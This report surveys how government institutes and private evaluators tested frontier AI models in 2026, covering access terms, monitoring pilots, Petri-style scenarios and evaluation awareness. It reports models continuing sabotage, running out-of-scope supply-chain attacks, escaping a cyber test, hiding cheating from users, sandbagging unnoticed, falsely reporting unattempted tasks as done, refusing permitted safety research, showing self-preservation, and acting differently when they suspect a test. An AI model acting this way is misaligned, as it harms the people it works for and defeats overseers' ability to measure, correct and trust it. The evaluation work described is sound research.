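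Anthropic printed UK AISI's findings on Opus 5 verbatim, so the institute could state its doubts without the company softening them. UK AISI saw no sabotage of safety research when it gave the model ordinary tasks. It then started the model partway through runs in which the model appeared to have already begun sabotaging the work. Opus 5 actively continued the sabotage in 2 of 1,482 runs, or 0.1%, compared with 13.6% for Mythos 5. The institute was not confident that these results would carry over to real use, because the model might have recognised the test. Its tests also covered only one type of harm, in a limited set of scenarios.

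Anthropic's own audit was broader, with about 3,200 automated investigations of each model, in which another model tried to provoke bad behaviour and a judge scored the results. On these results, Opus 5 was Anthropic's best-aligned model to date. The two teams reached similar conclusions using different methods, which is better evidence than either result alone.

Anthropic and UK AISI agreed less about cyber capabilities. Anthropic concluded that Opus 5 was less capable than Mythos 5, mainly because it was worse at turning software flaws into working attacks. On a test using the Firefox browser, Opus 5 produced full attacks in 52.4% of trials and Mythos 5 in 88.4%. UK AISI found the two models similar. Opus 5 completed The Last Ones in 8 of 10 attempts. On Doing Life, a newer range with basic defences, it got one step further than any earlier model, though it completed fewer steps on average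 than Mythos 5. Both findings could be right, because Anthropic measured how well the models build attacks from individual flaws, while UK AISI measured how far they get through a whole network. A reader with only Anthropic's benchmarks would have underestimated how close the models are at getting through a network.

The two sides' results differ more for GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI planted forbidden shortcuts in some very hard cyber challenges and checked whether its models would attack the surrounding test system to reach them. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol made a substantial attempt in 55.4% of runs and Astra made none. But in UK AISI's simulations of unsanctioned supply-chain attacks, Astra attacked more often than earlier OpenAI models. Both results can be true because the tests gave the models different opportunities to misbehave. OpenAI revised its card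 on 9 September to stress that seeing no failures in its tests did not prove the model reliable in other settings.

OpenAI did publish some unfavourable findings of its own. It reported that Astra was harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol and that, when instructed to, Astra underperformed on tests without being noticed. This ability gives outside testers more reason to run their own checks, even though OpenAI disclosed it.

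### Evaluators outside government

Companies also bring in private organisations, which differ a good deal in how freely they work. Some are contractors with a set task. Anthropic gave three of them the same example tasks it had used to test the safeguards of an earlier model, Claude Fable 5. Trajectory Labs spent roughly 100 hours and completed one task, using a method that Anthropic doesn't expect to work widely. 10a Labs spent about 16 hours and completed none. An automated attacker from Gray Swan, with 150 attempts per task, also completed none. These results are evidence about the tasks Anthropic chose, but much weaker evidence about faults it had not thought of.

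Gray Swan also measured Astra's resistance to instructions hidden in web pages, files and other outside material. Using a set of 1,810 known attacks, it estimated that an attacker with 15 attempts would succeed against Astra 8.5% of the time, down from 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

METR and Apollo Research have a role closer to that of the government institutes. METR measures how long and difficult a task AI agents can complete on their own, and Apollo Research studies deception by AI models. Anthropic lists METR, UK AISI and CAISI among its external evaluators, and OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 has a section on Apollo Research's tests for sandbagging. Neither organisation sells a competing model. Each can study its specialism in more depth than a government's general programme can, but neither has a government's classified knowledge.

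Tests of GPT-5.6 Sol show how their work can fit together. According to the trade news site Forkast, METR decided that none of its capability figures for the model were robust because of the tactics the model used during the tests. UK AISI studied the model's behaviour and found that it often left cheating out of the summaries it gave to users. Together, these findings suggest that both the model's scores and its own reports could have misled someone who relied on them.

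### Joint methods or separate ones

The case for joint testing is strongest when there are flaws to fix. CAISI knew how ChatGPT Agent was built, and OpenAI could fix the flaws within a day because it received a complete, working demonstration. Anthropic found that giving testers its safeguard designs and lists of known faults let them aim at likely weak points "rather than searching blindly". It also showed them the classifiers' scores as they worked, so they could see which attacks were getting closer to working. A team working entirely from outside would have spent much of its time rediscovering what the company already knew.

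Shared tools can also improve the tests. UK AISI worked with Anthropic and other researchers to develop new methods for making artificial situations look real, then used them to test Opus 5. UK AISI says these methods lowered the share of runs in which the model mentioned that it might be in a test. Neither organisation could easily have done this work alone, because Anthropic knows what real use of its models looks like and UK AISI has built many artificial situations.

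The drawback of sharing tools is that a fault in one affects everyone who uses it. ExploitGym, a benchmark of 869 real software vulnerabilities, came from several universities and research institutes working with Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Anthropic used it to measure Opus 5, and OpenAI built its test of forbidden shortcuts from the benchmark's hardest problems. If ExploitGym's tasks leave out some route by which a model can misbehave, both companies will miss it, and their matching results will seem to confirm each other. Anthropic's use of the benchmark had another weakness, because the same model carried out each attack and judged whether it had used the intended flaw. A model that misunderstood what counts as the intended flaw could make the same mistake in both roles.

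Developers may also train their models to pass tests they know well, even without meaning to. To guard against this, OpenAI built some of its alignment tests after Astra had finished training and kept some automated attackers out of the training data. An institute that designs its own tasks and keeps them private offers stronger protection.

The results for Opus 5 and Astra support separate test design, since in both cases the institute's tests showed something the developer's had not. The 2025 collaborations support sharing nearly everything else, including system designs, known faults and findings. Institutes can do both by learning how a system works from its developer but choosing their own tasks and scoring. A few common benchmarks are still needed to compare companies. The methods that Microsoft and the US centre plan to share will make their results easier to reproduce, but will also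 make both teams more likely to make the same mistakes. To reduce that risk, each team could work alone for the first few weeks before they compare lists of faults. The overlap between the lists would also give a rough idea of how many faults both teams had missed.

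## Agreeing what access the testers get

Both governments test frontier models under voluntary agreements, so testers see only what a developer consents to show them. The government and the developer must agree on which version of the model the testers get and for how long, whether its safeguards are on, whether the testers can read its chain of thought or examine its internals, and who may publish the findings. A gap in any of these terms can cause testers to miss behaviour.

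### The snapshot and the time allowed

Testers who receive only the final snapshot of a model can't see what earlier versions did. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives the example of the Hugging Face incident of July 2026, when OpenAI's agents escaped from a cyber test and broke into another company's systems. The problem arose much earlier in development, so testing the final snapshot could not have caught it. Developers also use new models internally before release, and Apollo worries that a misaligned model might use that time to corrupt its successor. Apollo was preparing to work inside AI companies when it published the paper, so it had an interest in arguing for embedded evaluators, but its point about timing is hard to dispute.

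Government testers have sometimes had earlier access. According to Ticong, Anthropic said in September 2025 that it had given them systems at several stages of development and in non-public configurations, along with internal security information.

An early snapshot may differ from what customers get. After UK AISI tested a pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI launched the model with stricter safeguards on high-risk cyber tasks and an extra check for users who wanted wider access, according to РБК-Украина's *GPT-6 Astra прошла самый сложный кибертест британского правительства*.

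Short tests usually miss rare behaviour. If a model does something forbidden in one run out of a thousand, testers need about 3,000 runs for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. UK AISI put GPT-6.2 Astra through 12 runs of its Zero Energy range in about four days, if Diario TI's dates are right. At the median time and cost of those runs, completing 3,000 in four days would require running about 480 at once and cost roughly $500,000. Short tasks cost much less, but they give a model fewer opportunities to do anything surprising.

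Testers also need time to reconsider their findings. CAISI changed its mind about the flaws it found in ChatGPT Agent, and might have dismissed them as harmless if its deadline had been earlier.

### Safeguards, reasoning and internals

Safeguards can hide a model's propensities by blocking the behaviour before anyone sees it. UK AISI therefore switched off GPT-6 Astra's cyber classifiers before testing whether the model would stay within the scope of a simulated security exercise. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that Astra carried out a complete supply-chain attack outside that scope in 29.2% of its runs. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3% of its own, and GPT-5.5 never did. Astra still attacked occasionally after the institute rewrote the instructions to say that only the listed local systems were in scope. OpenAI designed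 its standard safeguards to block such attacks, so the testers might have missed this behaviour if they had left the safeguards on.

Testing only with safeguards off can't show whether safeguards fail in combination, or how often the finished product refuses legitimate requests. CAISI often receives models with reduced safeguards, which suits its capability tests, but it needed the complete product to find the flaws in ChatGPT Agent.

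The Astra simulations also show why testers want access to the model's chain of thought. The model often asked for permission before attacking and received an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement. It sometimes treated this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. A tester who couldn't see that reasoning would have seen only a request, an apparent approval and an attack, and could reasonably have blamed the wording of the reply.

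In its sabotage study, UK AISI could read the full chain of thought of Anthropic's models but not of GPT-5. It also lacked full access to the reasoning of GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5. This makes it harder to tell a deliberate error from an accidental one in those models, or to notice that a model is holding back on a test. It also skews comparisons between companies. If testers count how often each model mentions that it might be in a test, a model whose reasoning they can't read will seem to suspect this less often than it does. A chain of thought is imperfect evidence, but without it testers can only judge a model by its actions and final answers.

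Access to a model's internals (the numerical activity inside it as it works) could help testers find behaviour that leaves no trace in the text, such as a hidden behaviour that hasn't yet been triggered or a motive the model never writes down. Developers mostly reserve this work for their own staff. Anthropic examined Opus 5's internals in its own audit, while UK AISI's published findings on the model are based on its behaviour.

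Some faults are in the company's systems rather than the model. In a pilot from 21 July to 11 August, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, examined how OpenAI monitors its own agents. They found several new vulnerabilities, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring, according to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. The two groups had access to internal code, documentation and some technical staff. Testers who could only send questions to a model would have been very unlikely to find the same vulnerabilities.

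### The right to publish

Publication terms determine what people other than the testers learn. METR and Redwood gave OpenAI a 61-page report and agreed to publish only a broad summary. OpenAI could redact sensitive information, and the two organisations couldn't independently disclose that it had done so, so readers of the summary can't tell whether something important is missing. OpenAI says it has fixed every vulnerability that affected its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood have not verified this.

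Secrecy also makes later tests worse. UK AISI based its supply-chain simulations on information about earlier incidents, and it calls such information a valuable tool for assessing behaviour. If testers keep an unexpected behaviour confidential, researchers elsewhere won't know to look for it.

### Mythos 5.1 and the American request

The disputes of 2026 were about whether testers would get a model at all. They began with Anthropic's Mythos models, which are unusually good at hacking. Anthropic held back Mythos Preview for that reason, and in April only some US agencies had it. Axios' *Future of Cybersecurity* named the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Commerce Department's testing centre among them, but not CISA, the agency responsible for civilian cyber defence. Later in the year, the US government temporarily blocked Anthropic from releasing its latest models to any foreign national,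 according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*.

Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 in September without a UK test and said the model was available only to a set of US organisations. It added that it was working with the US government to extend access to domestic and international partners as soon as possible, as Enikos' *ΗΠΑ* reports. The Cabinet Office said that UK AISI was still collaborating closely with Anthropic. UK AISI had tested the previous model, Mythos 5, even though Anthropic had also limited it to selected US organisations, so the restriction doesn't explain why the institute didn't test Mythos 5.1.

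A possible explanation came on 24 September, when Politico reported that the White House had asked Anthropic and OpenAI not to share their newest models with UK AISI until US agencies had tested them. The companies had released Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna two days earlier. According to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*, the request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director. A senior US official said the government wanted to make sure American systems were secure before partners received the models. The official said this was existing policy for every new frontier model because "they're American companies".

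A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg. OpenAI declined to comment to Bloomberg, and Anthropic declined to comment to Politico, so neither company has publicly connected the request to Mythos 5.1. The UK government played down the effect and said the institute continued to work closely with the US government and the companies. Henry de Zoete, the institute's chief executive, had already acknowledged in a letter to a parliamentary committee that the institute lacked access to Mythos 5.1. He wrote that UK AISI still had pre-release access to some of the world's most capable models, including GPT-6 Astra.

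Testing by US agencies leaves UK AISI less time to test a model before launch, though it doesn't rule out a British test. If the US agencies finish just before the launch, UK AISI gets the model too late for its findings to lead to changes before release. It can still find faults, but the public is exposed to them while the company fixes them.

An outside test of Mythos 5.1 would have been useful for checking the improvement Anthropic reported. Anthropic found severely harmful actions in about 30% of its simulation runs, down from roughly 80% for Mythos 5, but cautioned that the test doesn't predict real-world behaviour. UK AISI was well placed to run an outside test because it had recorded unauthorised actions by Mythos 5 a few weeks earlier. It could still study Claude Fable 5.1, the generally available version of the same underlying model, but that version blocks some of the sensitive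 work that Mythos 5.1 will do.

UK AISI had clearly not lost all pre-release access by December, since it was testing Gemini 4 Argon in October and a pre-release GPT-6.2 Astra in November. US agencies may have finished with GPT-6.2 Astra by then, or the White House may have relaxed its request; the public facts fit either explanation. Mythos 5.1 remains the clearest case of a model that the institute wanted to test but didn't get in time.

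### The American centre in 2026

The American request would make British testing depend on how quickly and how well US agencies do their own tests. The main US civilian agency for this work has had a difficult year.

In April, the White House asked CAISI's new director, a former Anthropic researcher, to resign days after he started. Some officials attributed this to the administration's feud with Anthropic, according to Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months. Bennet (2026), in *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*, reported that Arvind Raman, the head of NIST, would also serve as acting director. Raman was still acting director when Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* was published on 8 November, and the government does not appear to have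 named a permanent director since.

The centre has also stopped publishing its model assessments. In June, officials including Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, told it to stop while the administration carried out a new executive order. They also had it take down the announcement of its May agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI. The centre continued to test models internally. In August members of Congress asked why the reports had stopped, and in November the centre still wasn't publishing them.

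Some of the centre's work does reach the public through partners. In October the AI company Scale published DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions and the first benchmark from its partnership with the centre. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* reports that models often recognised that a question had both harmless and harmful uses, then answered it anyway, which surprised Scale's research lead. Scale had expected models to refuse more often when the risk was high and the benefit low, but found no such pattern. Other testers can use this kind of finding, but a partner's benchmark is a poor substitute for the centre's own reports on named models.

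By October the centre had its present name, CAISSI, which replaces "AI" with "super intelligence", the term Trump prefers. The new name brought no obvious change in resources. CAISSI receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget. Model costs alone for the 3,000 long runs described above would use a twentieth of CAISSI's annual budget.

Control has also moved towards the White House. On 12 October, CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* relayed a report in The Information that the administration planned to move three senior CAISSI officials to the White House, where they would report to Cairncross and to Michael Kratsios, who directs the Office of Science and Technology Policy. A White House official attributed the plan to coordination problems with the Commerce Department. In November, two former officials told the Associated Press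 that CAISSI staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office.

Critics fear that the White House will politicise the centre's decisions, and that officials might change or bury findings to please the technology industry. Others reply that being closer to Trump could give the centre more prominence and perhaps more money. This argument has some merit, because a centre with $10 million and an acting director needs both, and companies might be more willing to share models with a tester the president backs. OpenAI has asked policymakers to give the centre more money and support.

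So far, though, the evidence supports the critics on openness. The administration halted the centre's reports before the reporting line changed, and nobody has announced more money. This doesn't show that officials have altered any findings, but without published reports, outsiders would struggle to tell if they had.

### The voluntary framework of August 2026

The executive order behind the publishing halt also created a new way for the government to test models. *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported on 4 August that Trump had signed the order on 2 June and that, according to a White House official, agencies had completed the resulting framework by its deadline. CBS News reported on 10 September that the government had not published the framework, and no public version appears to have followed.

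Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) describes how the order is supposed to work:

1. A small group of national security officials builds a classified benchmark for advanced cyber capabilities.
2. The director of the NSA decides which models pass a classified threshold and so count as "covered frontier models".
3. Developers who take part give the government access to those models for up to 30 days before the first outside partners receive them.

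The NSA director helps both set and apply the standard. The Federation objects that nobody outside the process has both the expertise and the access to catch a mistake. It suggests using federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, as independent assessors. These centres already have secure facilities and don't depend on money from AI companies, although an extra assessor would add time and cost.

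Thirty days is much longer than the four that UK AISI apparently had with GPT-6.2 Astra. But the framework's benchmark covers only cyber capabilities, so a model could score below the threshold and still behave in unexpected ways, such as cheating, deceiving its users or sabotaging work. Testers could look for such behaviour during the 30 days, but measuring it isn't part of their task under the order.

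### Outside evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026, Anthropic pledged to host independent evaluators with the same access as its employees. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised to do the same. Evaluators with that access could follow a model through training and internal use, which would remove the main limits of testing a snapshot just before release.

OpenAI announced its first agreements on 16 November, in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. All four assessors are private organisations.

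| Assessor | What it will examine at OpenAI | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to subvert the means of aligning or controlling them | Six people for four months; two public reports |
| Goodfire | Models' internals during training | Findings mainly for OpenAI's researchers, with some publication |
| METR | Dangerous or unexpected behaviour that OpenAI's tests missed; whether OpenAI's own systems recognise it | Freedom to choose what to investigate in the first study; scope of the second still under discussion in November |
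| Transluce | Whether OpenAI's safety tests after training are sufficient | A further study planned for 2027, on how test results affect release decisions |

METR's first study comes closest to a search for behaviour that nobody has listed in advance. IT Pro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* says that METR's work will concentrate on OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. If the study goes well, METR will see behaviour as it develops, before OpenAI can train it away.

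Apollo's terms are the best documented. Its researchers can see relevant code, training data and intermediate snapshots, but only for models, periods and questions that OpenAI has agreed to. Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos* (2026) reports that OpenAI may withhold information for reasons of security, intellectual property or technical difficulty. Apollo can interview only authorised employees whom OpenAI selects. Apollo could therefore miss an unexpected behaviour that appeared in a training run outside the agreed scope, or that was noticed by an employee it can't interview.

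Apollo Research has better publication terms than METR and Redwood had in the summer. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says that Apollo can publicly explain the conditions and limitations of its work, including how redactions affect its conclusions. Apollo can't publish what it learned from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say that it refused, so readers will at least know roughly where information is missing.

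The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that the pilot falls short of Altman's promise. OpenAI offers access to "some of the same internal resources our researchers use". An employee working on the same problem could also follow it into other projects and talk to whoever knew most about it. OpenAI presents the pilot as part of its commitments under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the voluntary safety pact of September, and does not mention Altman's promise. thezvi reads this as a retreat but hopes the pilot will be a step towards full access.

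AI companies have reason to worry that evaluators could carry trade secrets to rivals. OpenAI's protocols address this directly with a secure site, disclosure of conflicts of interest and cooling-off periods, which weakens the case for OpenAI also choosing whom the evaluators may interview.

Embedded evaluators also make the government's role less clear. In the Associated Press report, Logan Koepke of the civil rights nonprofit Upturn asked what part government testing plays if companies hire their own evaluators. Governments still have classified knowledge and can compare rival developers. But Apollo may now see more of OpenAI's training process than either government institute usually does, and both institutes would have to negotiate for the same access.

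## Building situations that the model takes for real

Testers can't safely use a model owner's real research to find out whether the model would sabotage it, so they build an imitation. What they learn depends on whether the model behaves in the imitation as it would in the real setting. UK AISI's sabotage study by Souly and colleagues is a good example, partly because the researchers tested their set-up as well as the models.

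### How Petri stages a situation

The study builds on Petri, an open-source tool in which language models do most of the work of testing another language model. Anthropic's *Petri* (2025) describes the procedure:

1. A researcher writes a short "seed instruction" that sets out a scenario and what to look for. In one, a hospital administrator asks an AI system to review a patient's case. The files include a memo in which administrators plan to shut down systems that favour expensive treatments, and the AI is able to switch off its own monitoring.
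2. One model, the auditor, plays everybody and everything else. It writes the standing instructions for the model under test, sends the user's messages, invents tools and makes up what those tools return.
3. The auditor adapts as the conversation goes on. If the tested model refuses, or remarks that this looks like a test, the auditor can roll the conversation back to an earlier point and try something different from there.
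4. Another model, the judge, scores the transcript on 36 standard scales, such as deceiving the user. Researchers then read the transcripts that look most interesting.

Researchers can test an idea this way in minutes instead of building an environment by hand, but the auditor improvises, sometimes badly. Early versions asked leading questions and invented tools with vague names and no clear function. The tested models also reacted to how the story was set up, and some tried to report their employer for harmless acts such as dumping clean water into the ocean. A behaviour that depends that much on a story may not appear in ordinary work, which usually doesn't have one.

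Rolling back also makes it harder to measure how often a model mentions being tested. Suppose the model mentions a test in the first version of a conversation, and the auditor rolls back three times and gets three versions without any such remark. The rate for that run is 25% if every version is counted, 100% if a mention in any version is enough, and zero if only the last version counts. Souly and colleagues report all three measures.

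### A more convincing workplace

The UK researchers found that plain Petri often produced unrealistic conversations, with suspiciously convenient tools and obviously fake results. They built a scaffold that imitates Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant. To do this, they recorded the requests that Claude Code sends to Anthropic's servers and worked out from them what tools it has and how it manages long conversations. Because the scaffold had detailed instructions and a fixed set of tools, the auditor had much less to invent.

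In every scenario, the tested model helped to change, improve or monitor an AI model. Souly and colleagues varied four factors. The first was the purpose of the work, which was either safety, such as reducing a model's self-preservation or changing its values, or more general, such as improving its mathematics. The second was the activity, which might be generating training data, summarising experiments or choosing a monitor. The third was whether the model being changed was a different model or the tested model itself, which then faced a threat of replacement. The fourth was whether the tested model worked alone or with a user.

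Each task gave the tested model ways to do the job badly, and bad work would generally leave the other model unchanged or closer to the tested model's own values. A model disposed to protect itself or its values would therefore have a reason to sabotage some tasks and much less reason to sabotage others. By changing one factor and keeping the rest the same, the researchers could check whether sabotage was more common when the model had more reason for it.

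### No confirmed sabotage, and many refusals

| Model | Confirmed sabotage | Refusals of safety research | Mentions of testing, reasoning off / on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | none | far fewer than the two newer Claude models | generally fewer than the two newer Claude models |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | none | frequent | 26.5% / 36.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, pre-release snapshot | none | frequent | 12.7% / 17.1% |
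| GPT-5 | none | far fewer than the two newer Claude models | none seen, but its reasoning was hidden |

An automated grader flagged a small share of runs as sabotage. Souly and colleagues reviewed a subset of these by hand and judged every one a false alarm. In most, the model had given a reasonable justification for less-than-ideal work. They rightly claim only "no confirmed instances" of sabotage. They had no real examples to tune the grader on, so nobody knows how much sabotage it would miss.

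The refusals were unexpected because the researchers had designed the scenarios mainly to catch models secretly doing bad work. Sonnet 4.5 and the Opus 4.5 snapshot often objected that self-preservation can be valid, or that a model should be able to report wrongdoing. When the work involved their own training, they sometimes said humans should do it, and at other times offered recommendations but wouldn't make the changes themselves.

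The team expected some kind of unusual behaviour, because it had chosen its safety-related motivations after seeing how Sonnet 4.5 and an earlier snapshot of Opus 4.5 reacted to such requests. The test set-up also caused some of the refusals. The auditor had instructions to look for misalignment, and it sometimes turned a harmless task into a dubious one. For example, it changed a task about improving a model's mathematics into one about teaching the model to solve homework problems instead of giving students teaching advice. When the researchers removed those instructions, Sonnet 4.5 refused general research less often, but the Opus 4.5 snapshot refused it slightly more.

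Models also refused outside the test scenarios, in the researchers' own work, which is the best evidence that the refusals were not just a product of the test. Besides the refusal in an ordinary chat, there were refusals when a researcher asked Claude Code to help edit transcripts so that models would report being in real use during a test. Sonnet 4.5 refused until the researcher added a page explaining why the research mattered, and the Opus 4.5 snapshot refused even with the explanation. Two cases are too few to estimate how often this happens.

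The refusals also limit what the sabotage result can show, since a model that declines a task cannot sabotage it. In the scenarios without a user, both models often reported a task as finished without attempting it. They sometimes did the work after two or three automatic reminders. A company that checked only whether its agents had marked their tasks as complete would have missed the false reports.

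By the next model, Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic was looking for this behaviour and gave "Refusal to assist with AI safety R&D" its own section in the system card.

### Measuring whether a model recognises a test

A model can show evaluation awareness without any prompting, by remarking in its reasoning or answer that the situation might be a test. UK AISI used a language model to search the transcripts for such remarks and checked the flagged ones by hand. The Opus 4.5 snapshot made them roughly half as often as Sonnet 4.5. These figures count any mention, but a model often raised the possibility and then carried on as if the situation were real.

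To learn whether a model can recognise a test when someone asks it to, Souly and colleagues used two methods:

- In *pairwise comparison*, they showed the model two transcripts, one from a test and one from real use, and asked which was more likely to be the test. A model that can't tell will be right about half the time.
- In *post-hoc questioning*, they loaded a single transcript as though the model had just taken part in it, then asked whether it had been a test.

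A model might recognise a test from its environment, such as a tool that returns implausible results, or from the task itself, because few real users ask an AI system to make its successor less attached to survival. To separate the two causes, the researchers summarised real tasks from logs of UK AISI staff using Claude Code for their work, then ran the same tasks through the scaffold. If a model could still tell the two sets of transcripts apart, the environment must have been the cause.

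Most of the tested Claude models did worse than chance at telling the new scaffold from real use, and the best, the Opus 4.5 snapshot, was right 62% of the time. Sonnet 4.5 also judged the scaffold less test-like than plain Petri in 74% of comparisons. But the models could still reliably tell the sabotage scenarios from real use, and their reasoning often cited the high stakes and sensitive subject matter. UK AISI's *Investigating models for misalignment* concludes that the scaffold mostly dealt with awareness of being tested that came from the environment, but not awareness that came from the task.

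Task-driven awareness may be impossible to remove, because the task is what is being tested. The researchers argue that this awareness wouldn't matter if models met the same tasks in real use, since they would be equally suspicious there. That argument is sound but doesn't help much yet, because companies probably don't use these models for the most sensitive of these tasks.

Anthropic has since applied the same distinction to Petri itself. Its *Petri 2.0* (2026) added a classifier that checks each of the auditor's moves and sends it back for rewriting if it looks implausible. Together with better seed instructions, this cut mentions of testing by a median of 47.3% in Claude models. As a side effect, some models overlooked the planted opportunities for misbehaviour, which researchers had made less obvious. A falling rate of bad behaviour could therefore just mean that the model hadn't noticed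 the opportunity.

The next version of Petri added an optional component, Dish, that runs tests inside the model's real scaffold with its real standing instructions. In May 2026, Anthropic handed Petri's development to Meridian Labs, an independent nonprofit (Mitchell, 2026, *Anthropic hands Petri AI test tool to Meridian Labs*). Anthropic hopes the move will make Petri's results look neutral, which matters because both Anthropic and a government institute use the tool to test Anthropic's models.

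### Why recognition weakens a clean result

If a model never sabotages anything in a test, it may have no tendency to do so, or it may have recognised the test and held back. The transcripts can look the same in both cases.

Suppose a model sabotages 5% of the tasks it believes are real and none of the tasks it suspects are tests. If it believes all 100 test runs are real, testers have about a 0.6% chance of seeing no sabotage. If it suspects a test in 90 of those runs, it might sabotage only the other ten, and the chance of seeing none rises to about 60%. Testers who saw no sabotage would report 100 clean runs in both cases.

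Testers can't solve this by discarding the runs in which the model mentions a test, because it may recognise one without mentioning it. The lack of a mention is even weaker evidence when the model's reasoning is hidden, as GPT-5's was in the UK study. Apollo Research's *Apollo’s GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI’s system card)* reports that GPT-5 reasoned about how the environment would be graded in 48% of samples. The tests were different, but 48% is too far from UK AISI's count of zero to take that count at face value.

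The problem can be bad enough to stop an evaluation. Apollo received two early snapshots of Claude Opus 4.6, on 24 and 26 January 2026. Its preliminary tests found no severe misalignment, but the model mentioned testing so often that Apollo didn't think it could learn much more, according to the system card quoted in *Igor Ivanov's Shortform*.

A model can also mistake a real situation for a test, and suspecting a test does not always make it more careful. In the July 2026 incident at UK AISI, Mythos 5 claimed that its real targets were simulated.

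### Whether recognition changes behaviour

Researchers can check directly whether a model's stated awareness of being tested affects its behaviour by intervening on the model, for example by editing its reasoning. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites work by Schoen and colleagues in which adding or removing thoughts about being tested changed how often models took covert actions.

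Another way is to suppress the model's awareness that it is being tested. Researchers find a pattern of internal activity that distinguishes tests from real use, then push the activity away from that pattern while the model works. Developers call this steering. Anthropic did it for Opus 4.5 and again for Opus 4.6, when the need for it was clearer. The blogger thezvi, in *Claude Opus 4.6*, quotes Anthropic's finding that Opus 4.6 mentioned tests less than Opus 4.5 did but could often recognise them without saying so.

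According to hugobowne's summary of the system card in *Evaluation Awareness*, steering Claude Mythos Preview to suppress its awareness of being tested made it cooperate more with users who wanted to misuse it, but changed its rates of deception, power-seeking and self-preservation little. Even with this steering, it misbehaved less than unsteered Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. Across the six steering conditions, misbehaviour tended to be higher where awareness was higher, which doesn't fit the idea that awareness always hides misconduct.

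Experiments on two open models also gave mixed results. *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) tested whether suppressing awareness would reveal more self-preservation. In Llama 3.3 Nemotron 49B, suppressing awareness made almost no difference, while increasing it lowered the rate of self-preservation from 56.7% to 39.9%. In Qwen3-30B-Thinking, steering in either direction lowered the rate. The Qwen result suggests that steering can disturb a model in ways unrelated to awareness, so a change in behaviour after steering doesn't prove that awareness caused it.

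Making the test more realistic avoids that problem. Researchers in Anthropic's fellowship programme gave the auditor real instructions, tool definitions and code. Its test then looked more real than an actual transcript in 32.8% of comparisons, up from 4.6%. The rate at which models gamed their tasks didn't change significantly, so the less realistic tests had not been badly misleading, at least for that behaviour.

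In November 2026, OpenAI researchers Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen compared how six models treated warnings in a test and in similar real uses of Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. Unexpectedly, all six did worse in the test, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points, according to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026). The models mentioned being tested in 57.0% to 83.7% of test runs, compared with 4.6% to 23.5% of real ones.

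The probable reason is that the models often guessed wrong about what the test was for. When a model correctly inferred that it should respect warnings, it succeeded 61.3% of the time. When it thought the test was about resisting malicious instructions hidden in its material, it succeeded 22.8% of the time, presumably because it took the warning for an attack. The researchers caution that they matched tests to real cases only approximately. Still, the finding undermines the usual assumption that tests make models look better than they are, so testers can't correct for awareness by adding a few points to the failure rate.

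A small outside experiment found the more familiar pattern in Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, which cheated less when told it was being tested. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) added one line to a task with a planted shortcut, telling the model that the task belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour. Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while Fable 5.1's fell only from 57% to 53%. The experiment took a couple of days and used one environment, and peralice calls it very tentative. It suggests that a test that worked on one model may be much less informative about the next, even when the two are closely related.

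In March 2026 OpenAI reported some evidence on where this kind of reasoning comes from. During a part of o3's training that included no alignment training, the rate at which the model mentioned being in an alignment test rose from 2% to 20.6% on such tests. The model also reasoned more about graders and oversight in general, which OpenAI thinks is because this helps it score well on many kinds of task. In one test of whether the model would falsify a log, such reasoning fell from 54.9% to 2.7% of samples by release, and misbehaviour fell from 95.2% to 0.7%. OpenAI could not yet tell whether o3 had stopped thinking about the grader or had only stopped writing it down.

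#### The newest system cards

Several of Anthropic's 2026 system cards report signs that models recognise when they are being tested. Anthropic found "concerning hints related to evaluation awareness" in Opus 4.8. Mythos 5 showed significant awareness, which it did not always state, and Sonnet 5 mentioned tests significantly more often than earlier models.

In the most recent cards, developers try to count awareness whether or not the model mentions it. An investigator model with tools for examining the tested model's internals reviews each transcript, and a judge scores the result from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means the internal signs of awareness appear connected to something the model chose to do.

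| Model | Audit transcripts scoring 6 or more |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 32% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 35% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 36% |
| Claude Mythos 5.2 | 43% |

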